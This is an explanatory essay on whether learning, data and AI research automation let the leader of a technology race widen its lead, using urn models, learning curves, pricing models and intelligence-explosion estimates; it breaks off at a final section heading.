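# Whether faster learning lets the leader of a technology race pull further ahead, and what openness changes

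## What it means for a lead to grow

In a technology race, two or more competitors improve the same kind of technology, and each one's reward depends partly on how it compares with the others. The competitors may be firms with rival products, laboratories working towards the same result, or countries that want economic or military strength. Someone is usually ahead, but it is harder to tell whether being ahead helps the leader improve faster, so that the lead grows by itself, or whether followers imitate the leader and catch up.

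Economists and sociologists have long asked whether leaders pull further ahead, and advanced AI has revived the question. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes two opposing views. The first is that AI will spread as earlier technologies did, with early advantages wearing away as rivals invest and copy. The second is that AI differs enough from earlier technologies that a leader could entrench itself permanently. The disagreement is partly about facts, but it also arises because people use the word "lead" to mean several different things.

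If the first to finish a race takes the whole prize, winning by a day is as good as winning by a year. But some races have no finish line, and then the size of the lead matters, as does what the other competitors need. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip), draws this distinction. It argues that AI is a first-past-the-post contest only for the United States and China, because other countries can obtain AI that is good enough for their purposes without building the most advanced models themselves.

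### Capability gap and time lag

There are two common ways to measure a lead. The capability gap is how much better the leader's technology is than a follower's at one moment. The time lag is how long the follower takes to reach the level that the leader has now. If the leader's capability doubles at a regular interval, a simple formula connects them:

capability ratio = 2^(time lag ÷ doubling time)

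If a follower stays six months behind, the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's grows as progress speeds up. The leader is 2^(6/12), or 1.41, times as capable when its capability doubles every 12 months, and 2^(6/3), or 4, times as capable when it doubles every 3 months. If the ratio stays the same instead, the lag shrinks as progress speeds up.

| Leader's doubling time | Capability ratio if the follower stays 6 months behind | Time lag if the leader stays twice as capable |
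|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.41 | 12 months |
| 6 months | 2 | 6 months |
| 3 months | 4 | 3 months |

Suppose the leader's doubling time drops suddenly from 12 months to 3. Three months later the leader has doubled its capability, while the follower, still repeating the leader's earlier, slower progress, has improved by only 19 per cent. The ratio of their capabilities has risen from 1.41 to about 2.4. After six months it reaches 4 and stays there, even though the follower has done no worse than before.

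The measure that matters depends on the purpose. A customer comparing two products today cares about the capability gap, as does a general comparing two armies. A government that wants to know how soon many others will have a dangerous capability cares about the time lag.

The capability gap can be measured as a ratio or a difference. If one machine does 10 units of work and another does 5, and later they do 100 and 50, the difference has grown tenfold but the ratio is still 2. Economists usually take the difference of the logarithms, which treats equal ratios as equal gaps. Test scores are a poorer measure because a test has a maximum score. As both competitors approach it, the measured gap closes, even if the gap in their abilities beyond the test is growing.

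### Persisting, widening and taking most of the reward

A lead persists if the same competitor stays in front. It widens if the capability gap grows. An outcome is winner-take-most if one competitor ends up with most of the market, profit or power. People often confuse these claims, although each can be true without the others.

A leader that stays 1.41 times as capable for twenty years has a lead that persists but never widens. The more efficient technology also doesn't always take the market. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur gives the example of cotton spinning, where two machines, the ring frame and the mule, shared the market up to the 1920s. The mule was less efficient but could spin a wider range of cotton grades, and manufacturers differed in the cotton they could get. But where every buyer wants the best product and can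 have it, a slightly better product may earn nearly all the revenue.

Leads in capabilities and in rewards can even move in opposite directions. In a shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that a follower may close the gap in what its AI models can do and still fall further behind in how widely its economy uses them and in the computing infrastructure that runs them.

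The distinction matters in practice for AI, where talk of a single winner is common. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, describe the usual claim that firms that lead in AI will dominate their markets and move into new ones, and that countries that lead will be able to assert their political systems and values. They add that this narrative is itself pushing competitors into races, so a belief in winner-take-most can affect behaviour whether or not it is correct.

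### The Matthew effect

In a rich-get-richer process, being ahead raises the chance or the rate of further gains. In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), the sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the idea its best-known name, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew that promises more to everyone who already has. He drew so heavily on his colleague Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates that he later wrote that she should have been a co-author. The laureates repeatedly told her that famous scientists get too much credit for their contributions and unknown ones too little.

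To show that the credit was out of proportion, Merton looked at joint papers and at discoveries that two people made independently, where the work was the same or nearly the same. Two decades later, *The Matthew Effect in Science, II* (1988) added the example of the geneticist R. C. Lewontin and the biochemist J. L. Hubby, who published two papers side by side and took turns as first author. Lewontin was better known to the papers' readers, and the paper with his name first gathered some 525 citations, against 310 for the other. Both men considered the work fully joint and attributed the difference to the Matthew effect. The evidence is imperfect, because one paper held the method and the other the results, and readers may have had more use for the results.

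In all these cases, the rewards grow further apart even though the quality of the work does not. A gap in ability requires a further step, which Merton also described. Recognition brings a scientist better facilities, which make the next discovery easier. But he wrote in 1988 that the gaps "widen until dampened by countervailing processes".

### The Pólya urn

The simplest mathematical model of a rich-get-richer process is the Pólya urn, which Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923, according to *Time-dependent balls and bins model with positive feedback* (2018). The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. In economic uses, each colour is a technology or a firm, and each new ball is a customer.

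With this rule the shares of red and blue settle down, but at unpredictable levels. If there is one ball of each colour at the start, any final share of red between 0 and 100 per cent is equally likely. Early draws matter far more than late ones, because adding one ball to a thousand moves the shares by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An early lead therefore tends to last, but the leader's share does not tend to grow. If red has six balls out of ten, it has a 60 per cent chance of getting the next one, so its expected share after the draw is still 60 per cent.

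The result depends on the strength of the reinforcement. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) surveys and extends results on urns in which a colour with k balls gains the next ball with probability proportional to a weight such as k^β. The exponent β measures how strongly past success counts, and β = 1 gives the original urn.

| Strength of reinforcement | Chance that a colour ahead by 6 balls to 4 gets the next ball | Long-run result |
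|---|---|---|
| Weaker than proportional (β = 0.5) | 55% | Shares even out |
| Proportional (β = 1) | 60% | Shares settle at lasting values that chance decides |
| Stronger than proportional (β = 2) | 69% | One colour gets every ball from some point on |

The middle column shows why. A colour with 60 per cent of the balls needs a 60 per cent chance of being drawn each time to hold its share. At 55 per cent its share tends to fall, and at 69 per cent its share tends to rise, which raises its chance at the next draw.

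To see why the border is exactly at β = 1, suppose each colour gains balls independently, and a colour with k balls waits 1/k^β on average for its next one. The order in which the balls arrive then has the same probabilities as in the urn. If β is 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which add up without limit, so both colours keep gaining balls forever. If β is 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to less than 1.7. A colour can then gain infinitely many balls in a finite time, and once one colour does, the other gains no more in the urn.

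Above the border, the winner still depends partly on early luck. A colour that starts with less than half the balls can win, but the probability falls exponentially as the number of balls at the start rises. Below the border, the shares of equally attractive colours even out, whichever colour started ahead. Yet Gottfried and Grosskinsky report that for β between 0.5 and 1, the colour in front changes only a finite number of times, after which one colour leads for good. Whether that lead grows depends on whether it is measured in shares or balls. With β = 0.75, each time the urn grows sixteenfold, the leader's margin in share roughly halves while its margin in balls grows about eightfold.

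The urn is a limited model of real races. Gottfried and Grosskinsky warn that the feedback function is hypothetical and that researchers can barely measure it in real systems. In their version, a colour's weight also depends only on the number of balls of that colour, so the model can't represent competitors learning from each other.

### Arthur on increasing returns

Arthur reached a similar division by modelling adopters' choices. In his 1983 paper, two new technologies, A and B, compete for adopters who arrive in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half B, and each takes whichever is worth more to them at that moment. Under increasing returns, every adoption makes a technology more valuable to later adopters, for instance because experience using it leads to better versions.

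Suppose that A is worth 10 units more than B to people who prefer A, and that each past adoption adds 1 unit to a technology's worth. Once B is more than 10 adopters ahead, even people who prefer A choose B, and from then on B's lead can only grow. By chance, one technology or the other eventually gets far enough ahead for this to happen. Under diminishing returns, each adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric power uses up the best dam sites. A large enough lead then sends everyone to the technology that is behind, and the two end with equal shares. They also end with equal shares under constant returns, where past adoptions don't affect anyone's choice.

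Arthur's later article, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), became the standard reference for this result. The winning technology need not be the better one, knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict which technology will win, and ordinary taxes or subsidies may not dislodge the winner. The 1983 paper also contains an important exception. Both technologies can survive if the gains from experience run out, so that the value of each levels off.

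The competitors in Arthur's model are technologies. He assumes that anyone can use them and that nobody sets their price. The petrol engine can drive out the steam engine while dozens of firms build petrol engines. Lock-in to a design is therefore not evidence that one company or country will dominate.

### The gap equation

Neither the urn nor Arthur's model measures the capability gap directly. Sytsma's model does. He follows two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and takes the gap as the difference between the logarithms of their technology levels. Without the terms for other influences, such as how widely each bloc has deployed its AI, his equation for that gap comes down to one line:

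growth of the gap = (self-reinforcement − catch-up) × gap

Self-reinforcement is anything that lets a better technology speed up its own improvement. Catch-up is anything, such as imitation, that helps the follower more the further behind it is. Sytsma combines the two in a single number. If the number is negative, the gap closes, and if it is positive, the gap drives its own growth.

If a leader starts out twice as capable as its rival and the logarithmic gap between them has a growth rate of −0.14 a year, the gap halves in about five years. The leader is then 1.41 times as capable, and after ten years 1.19 times. At a rate of +0.14, it is 4 times as capable after five years and 16 times after ten. At zero, it stays twice as capable. The dispute over whether leads grow is largely about the sign of this rate, and the evidence for it differs by industry.

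The sign can also depend on whether the lead is measured in time or in capability. If a follower stays six months behind a leader that is speeding up, the time lag is constant but the capability gap widens, so two observers may agree on the facts and still disagree on whether the follower is keeping up. Even when the value is negative, a lead can persist if the leader has a separate, lasting advantage, such as better access to talent. The gap then settles at the size where catch-up just offsets that advantage.

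A positive value need not last. Merton cautioned that extending a local exponential trend is notoriously misleading. Sytsma also allows that if catch-up grows stronger as the gap widens, a gap that would otherwise have grown without limit levels off at a very large but finite size.

### Spillovers and openness

Much of the catch-up term consists of spillovers, which are knowledge that one competitor gains and that helps another without payment. A rival may gain this knowledge by reading a publication, hiring an engineer or taking a product apart, sometimes against the leader's wishes.

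Openness means deliberately making research results, code, data, model weights (the trained numbers that make an AI model work), safety methods or information on capabilities available to others. Merton noted that scientists have long had a reason to do this, since they establish a claim to a finding by giving it away and receiving the credit. Klinger and colleagues list three reasons that help explain why AI firms publish even though competitors may benefit: their techniques are worth most when combined with data and infrastructure they keep private, publishing attracts talented researchers, and some large technology companies work in adjacent markets and hardly compete.

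Data and infrastructure of this kind are complementary assets, the things a firm needs besides the idea in order to profit from it. A follower that lacks them gains less from openness, because a published method is of little use to a laboratory that cannot afford the computing power to run it. The gain also depends on what the leader chooses to share, since a developer can publish a method without releasing the weights, or release the weights but keep the training data.

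## Why learning by doing and data can widen a lead

The self-reinforcement in Sytsma's gap equation can come from several sources. The one with the longest history in economics is learning by doing, in which a firm gets better at making something by making it. A firm that has sold more has learnt more, and if that knowledge helps it sell still more, its lead can compound. The competitors here are mostly firms, and the lead is in cost or product quality.

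### Wright's learning curve

In 1936 Theodore Wright, an engineer at the American aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, reported that every time total aircraft production doubled, the labour needed to build a new aircraft fell by 20 per cent. Later researchers found the same pattern, with different percentages, in many other industries. The usual formula for the learning curve is:

cost of the xth unit = cost of the first unit × x^(−b)

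Engineers name a curve after the share of cost that remains after each doubling. On an 80 per cent curve, b is about 0.32, because 2^(−0.32) is 0.8. Most curves lie between 75 and 90 per cent, though repetitive electronics manufacturing has curves of 90 to 95 per cent, which means slower learning.

Suppose two firms are on the same 80 per cent curve, and the leader has made 400 units while the follower has made 100. The leader is two doublings ahead, so its unit cost is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent, of the follower's. If each firm then makes 400 more, the leader will have made 800 and the follower 500, and the leader's unit cost will be 86 per cent of the follower's. Both firms' unit costs fall, but the follower's falls further for the same extra output, so learning alone narrows the gap.

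The leader can keep its advantage only by outselling the follower. To hold its cost at 64 per cent of the follower's, it must keep its total output four times as large, so it must win four of every five new sales. The table shows three ways the two firms might divide the next 800 sales.

| Leader's share of the next 800 sales | Total output afterwards | Leader's unit cost as a share of the follower's |
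|---|---|---|
| 50% | 800 and 500 | 86% |
| 80% | 1,040 and 260 | 64% |
| 90% | 1,120 and 180 | 56% |

As in the Pólya urn, the border lies where the leader's share of new sales equals its share of past output.

The evidence that costs fall as experience accumulates is stronger than the evidence that experience causes the fall. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared six forecasting rules on cost and production records for 62 technologies, using the earlier years to predict the later ones. Wright's rule predicted best, but it only narrowly beat a version of Moore's law, in which costs fall over time regardless of production. If costs fall mainly with time, a leader gains little advantage from its extra output. Experience is also hard to separate from scale, because the firm that has produced the most often has the largest factory.

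In the late 1960s, the Boston Consulting Group nevertheless used the curve to advise managers to seek a large market share early. More sales would bring more experience, which would lower costs and then prices, and lower prices would win more sales. But rivals can follow the same advice, so the result depends on how the firms respond to each other.

### From lower costs to monopoly

If buyers don't care whose product they get, the firm that can charge the least makes every sale. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1988), in *Learning-by-Doing, Market Structure and Industrial and Trade Policies*, identify when competition between learning firms persists and when it leads to monopoly.

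The two firms on the 80 per cent curve show how a monopoly can form. Suppose the follower's unit cost is now $100, the leader's is $64, and a buyer wants 400 units. The follower's costs would fall as it filled the order, to an average of about $73 a unit, so it could bid that low and still break even. But the leader's costs would also fall, to an average of about $57, so it can bid $72, win the order and make about $15 a unit. The leader has then made 800 units to the follower's 100, and its unit cost is 51 per cent of the follower's.

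Accepting a loss on this order in the hope of winning the next one doesn't help the follower either, because the leader could fill both orders for less. The same holds for any number of orders, as long as the two firms are on the same curve and neither learns from the other.

A firm that hasn't yet entered the market is in an even worse position. In a 1985 discussion paper with the same title, Dasgupta and Stiglitz considered an incumbent whose rival could enter at any time by spending a small sum it could never recover. In their central example, the possibility of entry had no effect on the incumbent's behavior. If the two firms would compete on price after entry, the incumbent could undercut the rival, leaving it no profit from which to recover the cost of entering. The rival therefore stays out, and the incumbent doesn't need to lower its price to keep it out.

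The argument also applies to competition between countries. Dasgupta and Stiglitz find that a government is sometimes right to protect a young industry while it gains experience. But they argue that there may be a case for subsidising imports instead if foreign firms are likely to learn far better than domestic ones.

When firms become more efficient with experience, the number of firms also depends on how much further experience helps them. Adlakha, Johari and Weintraub (2010) show in *Equilibria of Dynamic Games with Many Players* that if learning has decreasing returns, so that additional experience helps an already experienced firm less, the market fragments and every firm has a small share. Increasing returns point towards a few dominant firms. However, their result describes markets with very many firms, and the outcome between two can be different.

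### Why a firm may sell below cost

When buyers care whose product they get, as they often do, a small cost advantage no longer wins every sale. *The Learning Curve, Market Dominance, and Predatory Pricing* (1994), by Luis Cabral and Michael Riordan, models this case. Two firms sell different versions of a product to buyers who arrive one at a time. Neither firm knows which version the next buyer will prefer, so a lower price makes a sale more likely but not certain. Each sale moves the seller one step down its learning curve until it reaches the bottom, where its costs stop falling.

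A sale brings a firm more than the buyer's money. It also gives the firm experience that would otherwise go to its rival. A firm that looks ahead therefore sets its price as follows:

price = present unit cost − value of winning + mark-up

The value of winning is the difference between the firm's future profits if it makes the sale and its future profits if the rival does. The mark-up depends on how readily buyers would go elsewhere. Suppose a firm has a unit cost of $10 and would normally add a mark-up of $5. It expects future profits of $12 if it makes the next sale and $5 if its rival does, so the value of winning is $7. It charges $10 − $7 + $5, or $8, which is $2 below cost. The $2 loss is an investment in experience, and the firm would make it even if it had no hope of driving its rival out.

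Both firms consider the value of winning a sale when they set prices, so the leader's lower cost doesn't guarantee that it will charge less. Cabral and Riordan call it increasing dominance when the leader is more likely than its rival to make the next sale. In their model, this happens when the leader's unit cost minus the value of winning is lower than its rival's.

| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
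| Present unit cost | $6 | $10 |
| Future profits if it makes the sale | $20 | $12 |
| Future profits if its rival makes the sale | $16 | $5 |
| Value of winning | $4 | $7 |
| Unit cost minus value of winning | $2 | $3 |

The follower gains $3 more from winning the sale than the leader does, because it has more left to learn. But its unit cost is $4 higher, so the leader is more likely to win. If the leader's unit cost were $8, the follower would be more likely to win and the lead would tend to shrink.

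Whether the leader or the follower has more to gain from a sale depends on the two firms' combined future profits. In the example, those profits total $25 if the leader makes the sale and $28 if the follower does, so the sale is worth $3 more to the follower. The leader has more to gain when a wider lead would raise the combined total. This can happen because evenly matched firms compete away each other's profits, while a firm far ahead can charge more.

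Cabral and Riordan prove that increasing dominance holds if firms give future profits either very little weight or almost as much weight as present ones. In both cases, the leader's chance of a sale also rises with the length of its lead. When future profits hardly count, increasing dominance holds because only present costs matter and the leader's are lower. Between these extremes, it depends on details such as the shape of the learning curve.

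Even when increasing dominance holds, the lead in this model doesn't last forever. Some buyers always prefer the follower's version, so the follower keeps selling and eventually reaches the bottom of the learning curve too, where the two firms have equal costs. A permanent lead requires something else, such as the follower closing down before it catches up.

If the follower might go out of business, the leader has another reason to keep its prices low. Cabral and Riordan (1997), in *The Learning Curve, Predation, Antitrust, and Welfare*, show that predation, in which a firm gives up profit to push a rival out, can be a rational strategy for firms that learn. They also show that regulators can't recognise predation by checking whether prices are below cost, because a firm may sell below cost only to gain experience, and may engage in predation at a price above cost. They find that whether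 banning predation would help consumers depends on the details of the market.

### Learning from users' data

For many digital products, experience takes the form of data. More users give a firm more data, which it uses to improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) calls this cycle data-enabled learning. Data mostly makes a product more valuable to its users, whereas experience made Wright's aircraft cheaper to build. A firm can also tailor improvements to one customer, or improve the product while customers are still using it.

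Hagiu and Wright distinguish two forms of learning from customer data. In across-user learning, data from one customer improves the product for everyone, as when Google Maps uses the movements of all its drivers to predict traffic. In within-user learning, a customer's data improves the product only for that customer, as when Google's Nest thermostat learns what temperatures its owner likes.

Their basic model has two firms with equal production costs, which compete on price for the same customers in every period. What a product is worth to a customer is:

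value = value without data + f(number of past customers)

Each firm can have its own function f, which rises as the firm serves more customers, up to a ceiling. All customers value the products alike, so one firm wins all of them in each period. With across-user learning, the firm that wins once also wins every later period. Both firms know this, so both may be willing to price below cost to win the first time.

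A firm that starts with less data can still win. Suppose two products are each worth $10 without data. Data adds $4 to the incumbent's product and can't add any more. The entrant has no data yet, but it has a better algorithm, and after one period of sales its data will add $6. To win the first period, the entrant has to sell at $4 below cost. In every later period its product is worth $2 more than the incumbent's, so it can earn $2 per customer. If the entrant values a dollar of profit next period at 90 cents now, those later profits are worth $18 at the start, which is more than the $4 loss. The incumbent has nothing left to learn, so it could keep the entrant out only by selling at a loss in every period.

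The prospect of future learning can therefore matter more than the data a firm already holds. It also complicates proposals to make leaders share their data. In Hagiu and Wright's model, customers generally benefit when the losing firm can learn more. But if firms expect a data-sharing requirement, they may offer customers smaller subsidies, which can leave customers worse off.

Within-user learning protects a firm by making it harder for customers to leave. Someone who has used a thermostat for a year would have to train a rival's thermostat from scratch. Hagiu and Wright find that a firm wins under the same conditions with both kinds of learning, but earns more when the learning is across users. Customers who expect to become tied to a product would benefit later from a strong rival, so the winner has to offer them a better price.

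When a product learns in both ways, customers' expectations start to matter. A customer who will find it hard to leave wants the product that other people will pick, because their data will keep improving it. So a firm can win because everyone expects it to. Hagiu and Wright think Google probably benefits from this in web search, even though anyone can switch to its competitor Bing for free.

Web search also provides some direct evidence that data improves a product. According to Hagiu and Wright, Schaefer and colleagues (2018) found that search results improved as the search engine had more data on previous searches, and that information about the individual user was particularly valuable. Search engines therefore seem to benefit from both kinds of learning. But this finding doesn't show that a smaller rival can't compete, because that depends on how much worse its results are and whether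 users notice.

### How quickly extra data loses its value

Simple statistics suggests that the first data a firm collects is far more useful than later data. Suppose a firm wants to know what share of its users like a feature, and about half do. With answers from 100 users, its estimate has a typical error of 5 percentage points. With 10,000 users the error is 0.5 points, and with a million it is 0.05. A rival with 10,000 answers has a hundredth of the data of a leader with a million, but its typical error is less than half a percentage point larger, a difference customers are unlikely to notice.

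Learning about rare events takes a lot of data. If people type a certain query once in every million searches, a search engine with a million past searches has about one example of it, while one with a billion has about a thousand. Hagiu and Wright (2021), in *Is knowledge power?*, call these events edge cases and argue that they can keep data valuable for a long time. Edge cases such as a dust storm matter a great deal for self-driving cars, but edge cases matter little for film recommendations.

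A graph of accuracy can understate the value of extra data. Hagiu and Wright use the example of Mobileye, whose systems warn drivers of possible collisions. A moderate amount of driving data might be enough for 90 per cent accuracy, while 99 per cent takes much more and 99.99 per cent more again. The final improvements look tiny on a graph, but where lives depend on the system, they may be worth more than all the earlier ones because they can make it safe enough for wide use.

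Smart thermostats are at the other extreme, because they learn their owners' preferences quickly. Hagiu and Wright say this is partly why Nest, the first company to make them, now has strong competitors such as ecobee and Honeywell.

A leader can also have valuable data and still lack a lasting advantage. A large stock of data is little use if it soon becomes irrelevant. If the improvements are visible, as new design features in software often are, a rival can copy them without having the data. A rival may also find other data that works as well. The Japanese start-up VAAK acquired 100,000 hours of shop surveillance video to train software that detects shoplifting, but other companies can get similar video fairly easily. The video app TikTok is better protected, because no good substitute exists for its data on what its users like.

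Speech recognition shows how the advantage of learning from customers can disappear. Early programs had to learn each user's voice, and they became more accurate the longer that person used them. Researchers then developed systems that could understand almost anyone after training on existing databases, and many companies began to offer them. According to *Data-enabled learning* (2021), an article published by the economics consultancy Oxera, learning from customers has lost most of its value in some applications of this technology.

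A company with large amounts of data may also lack the data a new product needs. The company x.ai made software that arranged meetings by email. Its founder, Dennis Mortensen, said that Google had no useful data for this task, even though it ran Gmail and Google Calendar. None of Google's records showed how people reply when an AI agent proposes a time.

### AI models and the number of firms

Learning from users may also help the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models behind services such as ChatGPT. Schrepel and Pentland (2023), in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models*, argue that the effect depends on the kind of model and expect it to be strongest for models that serve the general public. More users give the developer more data for improving such a model, and more revenue to spend on exclusive databases and advertising. For models that serve one industry,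 the benefit stays within that industry. It is smallest for personal models, because adjusting a model to one person does little for anyone else.

Even for general models, Schrepel and Pentland expect the effect to weaken, because the ten-millionth user improves a model less than the first. They predict that large developers will at first improve faster than small ones, but smaller developers will eventually have enough users to reach similar quality. A large developer might still dominate the market because of customers' habits or its ties to other products, even if its model was no better.

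The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra put more weight on costs than on users' data. One of them summarized their working paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, in *Neural Network Effects* for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. When they wrote, in late 2024, training one of the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while running it afterwards was relatively cheap. If training costs $500 million, a developer with 100 million customers has to recover $5 from each, compared with $50 for a developer with 10 million. A developer can also spread the cost further by adapting the same model to many uses, from copyediting to medical diagnosis.

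The necessary inputs are also scarce. Korinek and Vipra found that the computing power used for the most advanced models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year over the previous 15 years. Developers were running out of high-quality public text, which made private data more valuable. Few people had the skills to build such models. Early leaders had already secured much of the available supply of these inputs.

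High costs limit the number of firms that can compete, but they don't by themselves widen the leader's advantage, because several large companies can afford to train an advanced model and each must spend the money again for every new one. For the gap to widen, the leader's success has to make its next model better than its rivals' models. Korinek and Vipra describe two feedbacks that could do this: data from users and the use of AI systems to develop their successors. They also expect customers to stay with a system they know, which protects the leader's market share but doesn't directly improve its technology.

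Korinek and Vipra consider network effects, a common cause of monopoly, less important for AI models than for social media, because an AI model can be useful to someone who is its only customer, while a social network is useful only if a person's friends are on it.

The market did not look like a monopoly in October 2024. Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies with models that had surpassed the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. This is evidence that competitors were not far behind in time, but the gap in capability was not necessarily shrinking, since OpenAI had released seven updates in the meantime. It had also cut the cost of generating output by 92 per cent. Some observers thought the leading developers were barely covering the cost of running their models.

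Korinek and Vipra compare these prices to textbook competition, in which rivals with similar products drive the price down to cost. Cabral and Riordan's pricing rule suggests that developers may instead have kept prices low to win users, whose data and habits could bring later profits. Low prices are therefore consistent both with a market in which no firm can get far ahead and with one in which firms are competing to do so. To tell the two apart, one would need to know whether the developers that gained the most users then improved their models faster than the rest.

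## Why AI that speeds up AI research could make a lead self-reinforcing

An aircraft maker gets better with practice, but its aircraft don't help design the next model. AI systems can write code, run experiments and analyse results for the people building their successors. Using AI systems to develop better ones is called AI research automation. It may give AI developers a stronger feedback loop than learning by doing or user data does.

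The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good was writing about how fast AI would improve, which is a separate question from whether one developer would leave the others behind.

### How a better model could widen a lead

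Suppose developer A has a better AI system than developer B, and each uses its own system for AI research. A's research then goes faster, so its next model is better or arrives sooner, and that model speeds up A's research more than B's model speeds up B's. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, concludes that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, also think fairly small differences in technical skill could become large differences in capability and power.

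For this to happen, A has to use its best systems before B can. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that developers use the relevant systems internally first, and that a lot of automation could happen before outsiders know about it. Suppose a new model doubles the speed of research, and A has it for three months before putting it on sale. In those three months, A does work that would have taken six at the old pace, while B does three months' work. Once B buys the model, the two work at the same speed, and A gains nothing more unless it already has a newer model in house.

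The argument also assumes that a shortage of research labour is holding back progress. The leading developers employ thousands of researchers, but Chan and colleagues estimate that one developer's computers could do the work of millions of top researchers if AI systems reached expert level at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's. These AI researchers would still achieve little if they had to wait for computing power to test their ideas.

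For A's lead to reinforce itself, returns to research also must not fall too fast. If each discovery makes the next one much harder, A soon gains little from its faster research.

Finally, A's results have to stay inside the company, because spillovers would let B benefit from A's faster research too. Selling the model is less risky for A, because customers can use it without learning how A built it.

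### The software intelligence explosion

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined the assumption about returns in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They asked what would happen if AI did all AI research while the number of chips stayed the same. All progress would then come from software, such as better algorithms and training data. A developer can use better software almost immediately, whereas new chips and data centres take years to build.

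A fixed number of chips can still supply a growing amount of research labour, because more efficient AI does more work on each chip:

research labour = computing power × efficiency

If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, but ideas also get harder to find. Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles.

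If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much work as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it, so it takes the same time. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 79 per cent as long as the last, and if r is 0.75, each takes 26 per cent longer. A software intelligence explosion therefore requires r to be greater than 1.

Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. At those values, and with no other obstacles, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They caution that the estimates come from limited data. The size of an explosion would also depend on factors that Davidson and Houlden include in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, such as the initial speed-up from automation, the difficulty of dividing research among more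 workers, and how far software is from its limits.

A larger workforce isn't necessarily a better one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the usual model implies enough first-year students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks AI can't do limit overall progress, while improving capability alone spreads the same computing power over more tasks.

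In Tadepalli's model, an explosion requires returns above 1 on both measures. He estimates 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with wide margins of error. Because the efficiency estimate is so close to 1, an explosion occurred in only 49 per cent of his simulations. That figure isn't an overall probability, because the model leaves out the computing power that experiments and training need.

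Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could sustain its own acceleration before AI does all of the research. They measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. On their assumptions, each point on the index takes about 15 per cent more research effort than the one before, so each point must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for the acceleration to sustain itself. Engineers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. Spread over the 16 points Claude had gained, that is about 9 per cent a point, which is below the required 15 per cent. The engineers probably overestimated the effect, so the true figure may be lower, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is rising.

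### What acceleration does to the gap

The condition on r describes the speed of progress, but we can also use it to work out how the gap between two developers changes. Suppose developer A fully automates its research and doubles the efficiency of its AI in the first six months. Developer B has the same computing power and follows the same path six months later, without learning anything from A. The table shows the ratio of A's AI efficiency to B's.

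| Months after A automates | r = 0.75 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 18 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| 24 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

B is always exactly six months behind, but when r is 1.5, A goes from twice as efficient as B to more than ten times as efficient in a year and a half. In this simple case, r must be above 1 both for an intelligence explosion to happen and for the capability gap to widen. If r is below 1, full automation still speeds up research at first, but the gap then narrows even though B learns nothing from A.

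The gap can't widen forever, because software has limits. If both developers face the same limit, B reaches it six months after A does, and the gap closes. A's lead could therefore be enormous but brief, and its importance would depend on what A did before B caught up.

The lead might also be limited to certain kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first where computers can easily check the results, such as in software and mathematics. A could then be far ahead in those areas without having much better AI for running a hospital or negotiating a contract.

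### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered what the leader might do with such a lead. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one project to dominate the world completely. The claim that a project could gain this advantage is much stronger than the claim that one company would take most of the market.

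Bostrom argued that the outcome depends on how long the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes compared with the time lag between projects. If the transition takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish it before any other project begins. If it takes decades, several projects are likely to go through it at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either is possible. A six-month lead could be decisive if the transition is fast but unimportant if it is slow.

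Even a very large lead in AI gives its owner power only if the owner can use it. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace, where AI can act without anyone building new weapons. In other areas, even superhuman AI might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. The spread of AI to other countries and companies could also preserve checks on power.

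Chan and colleagues warn that a country that expects a rival to gain a decisive lead might threaten or attack the rival before it does. An attack that destroyed data centres or cut off the supply of chips would slow the leader's research, and the models of a software intelligence explosion don't include this possibility.

### A reproduction number for AI research

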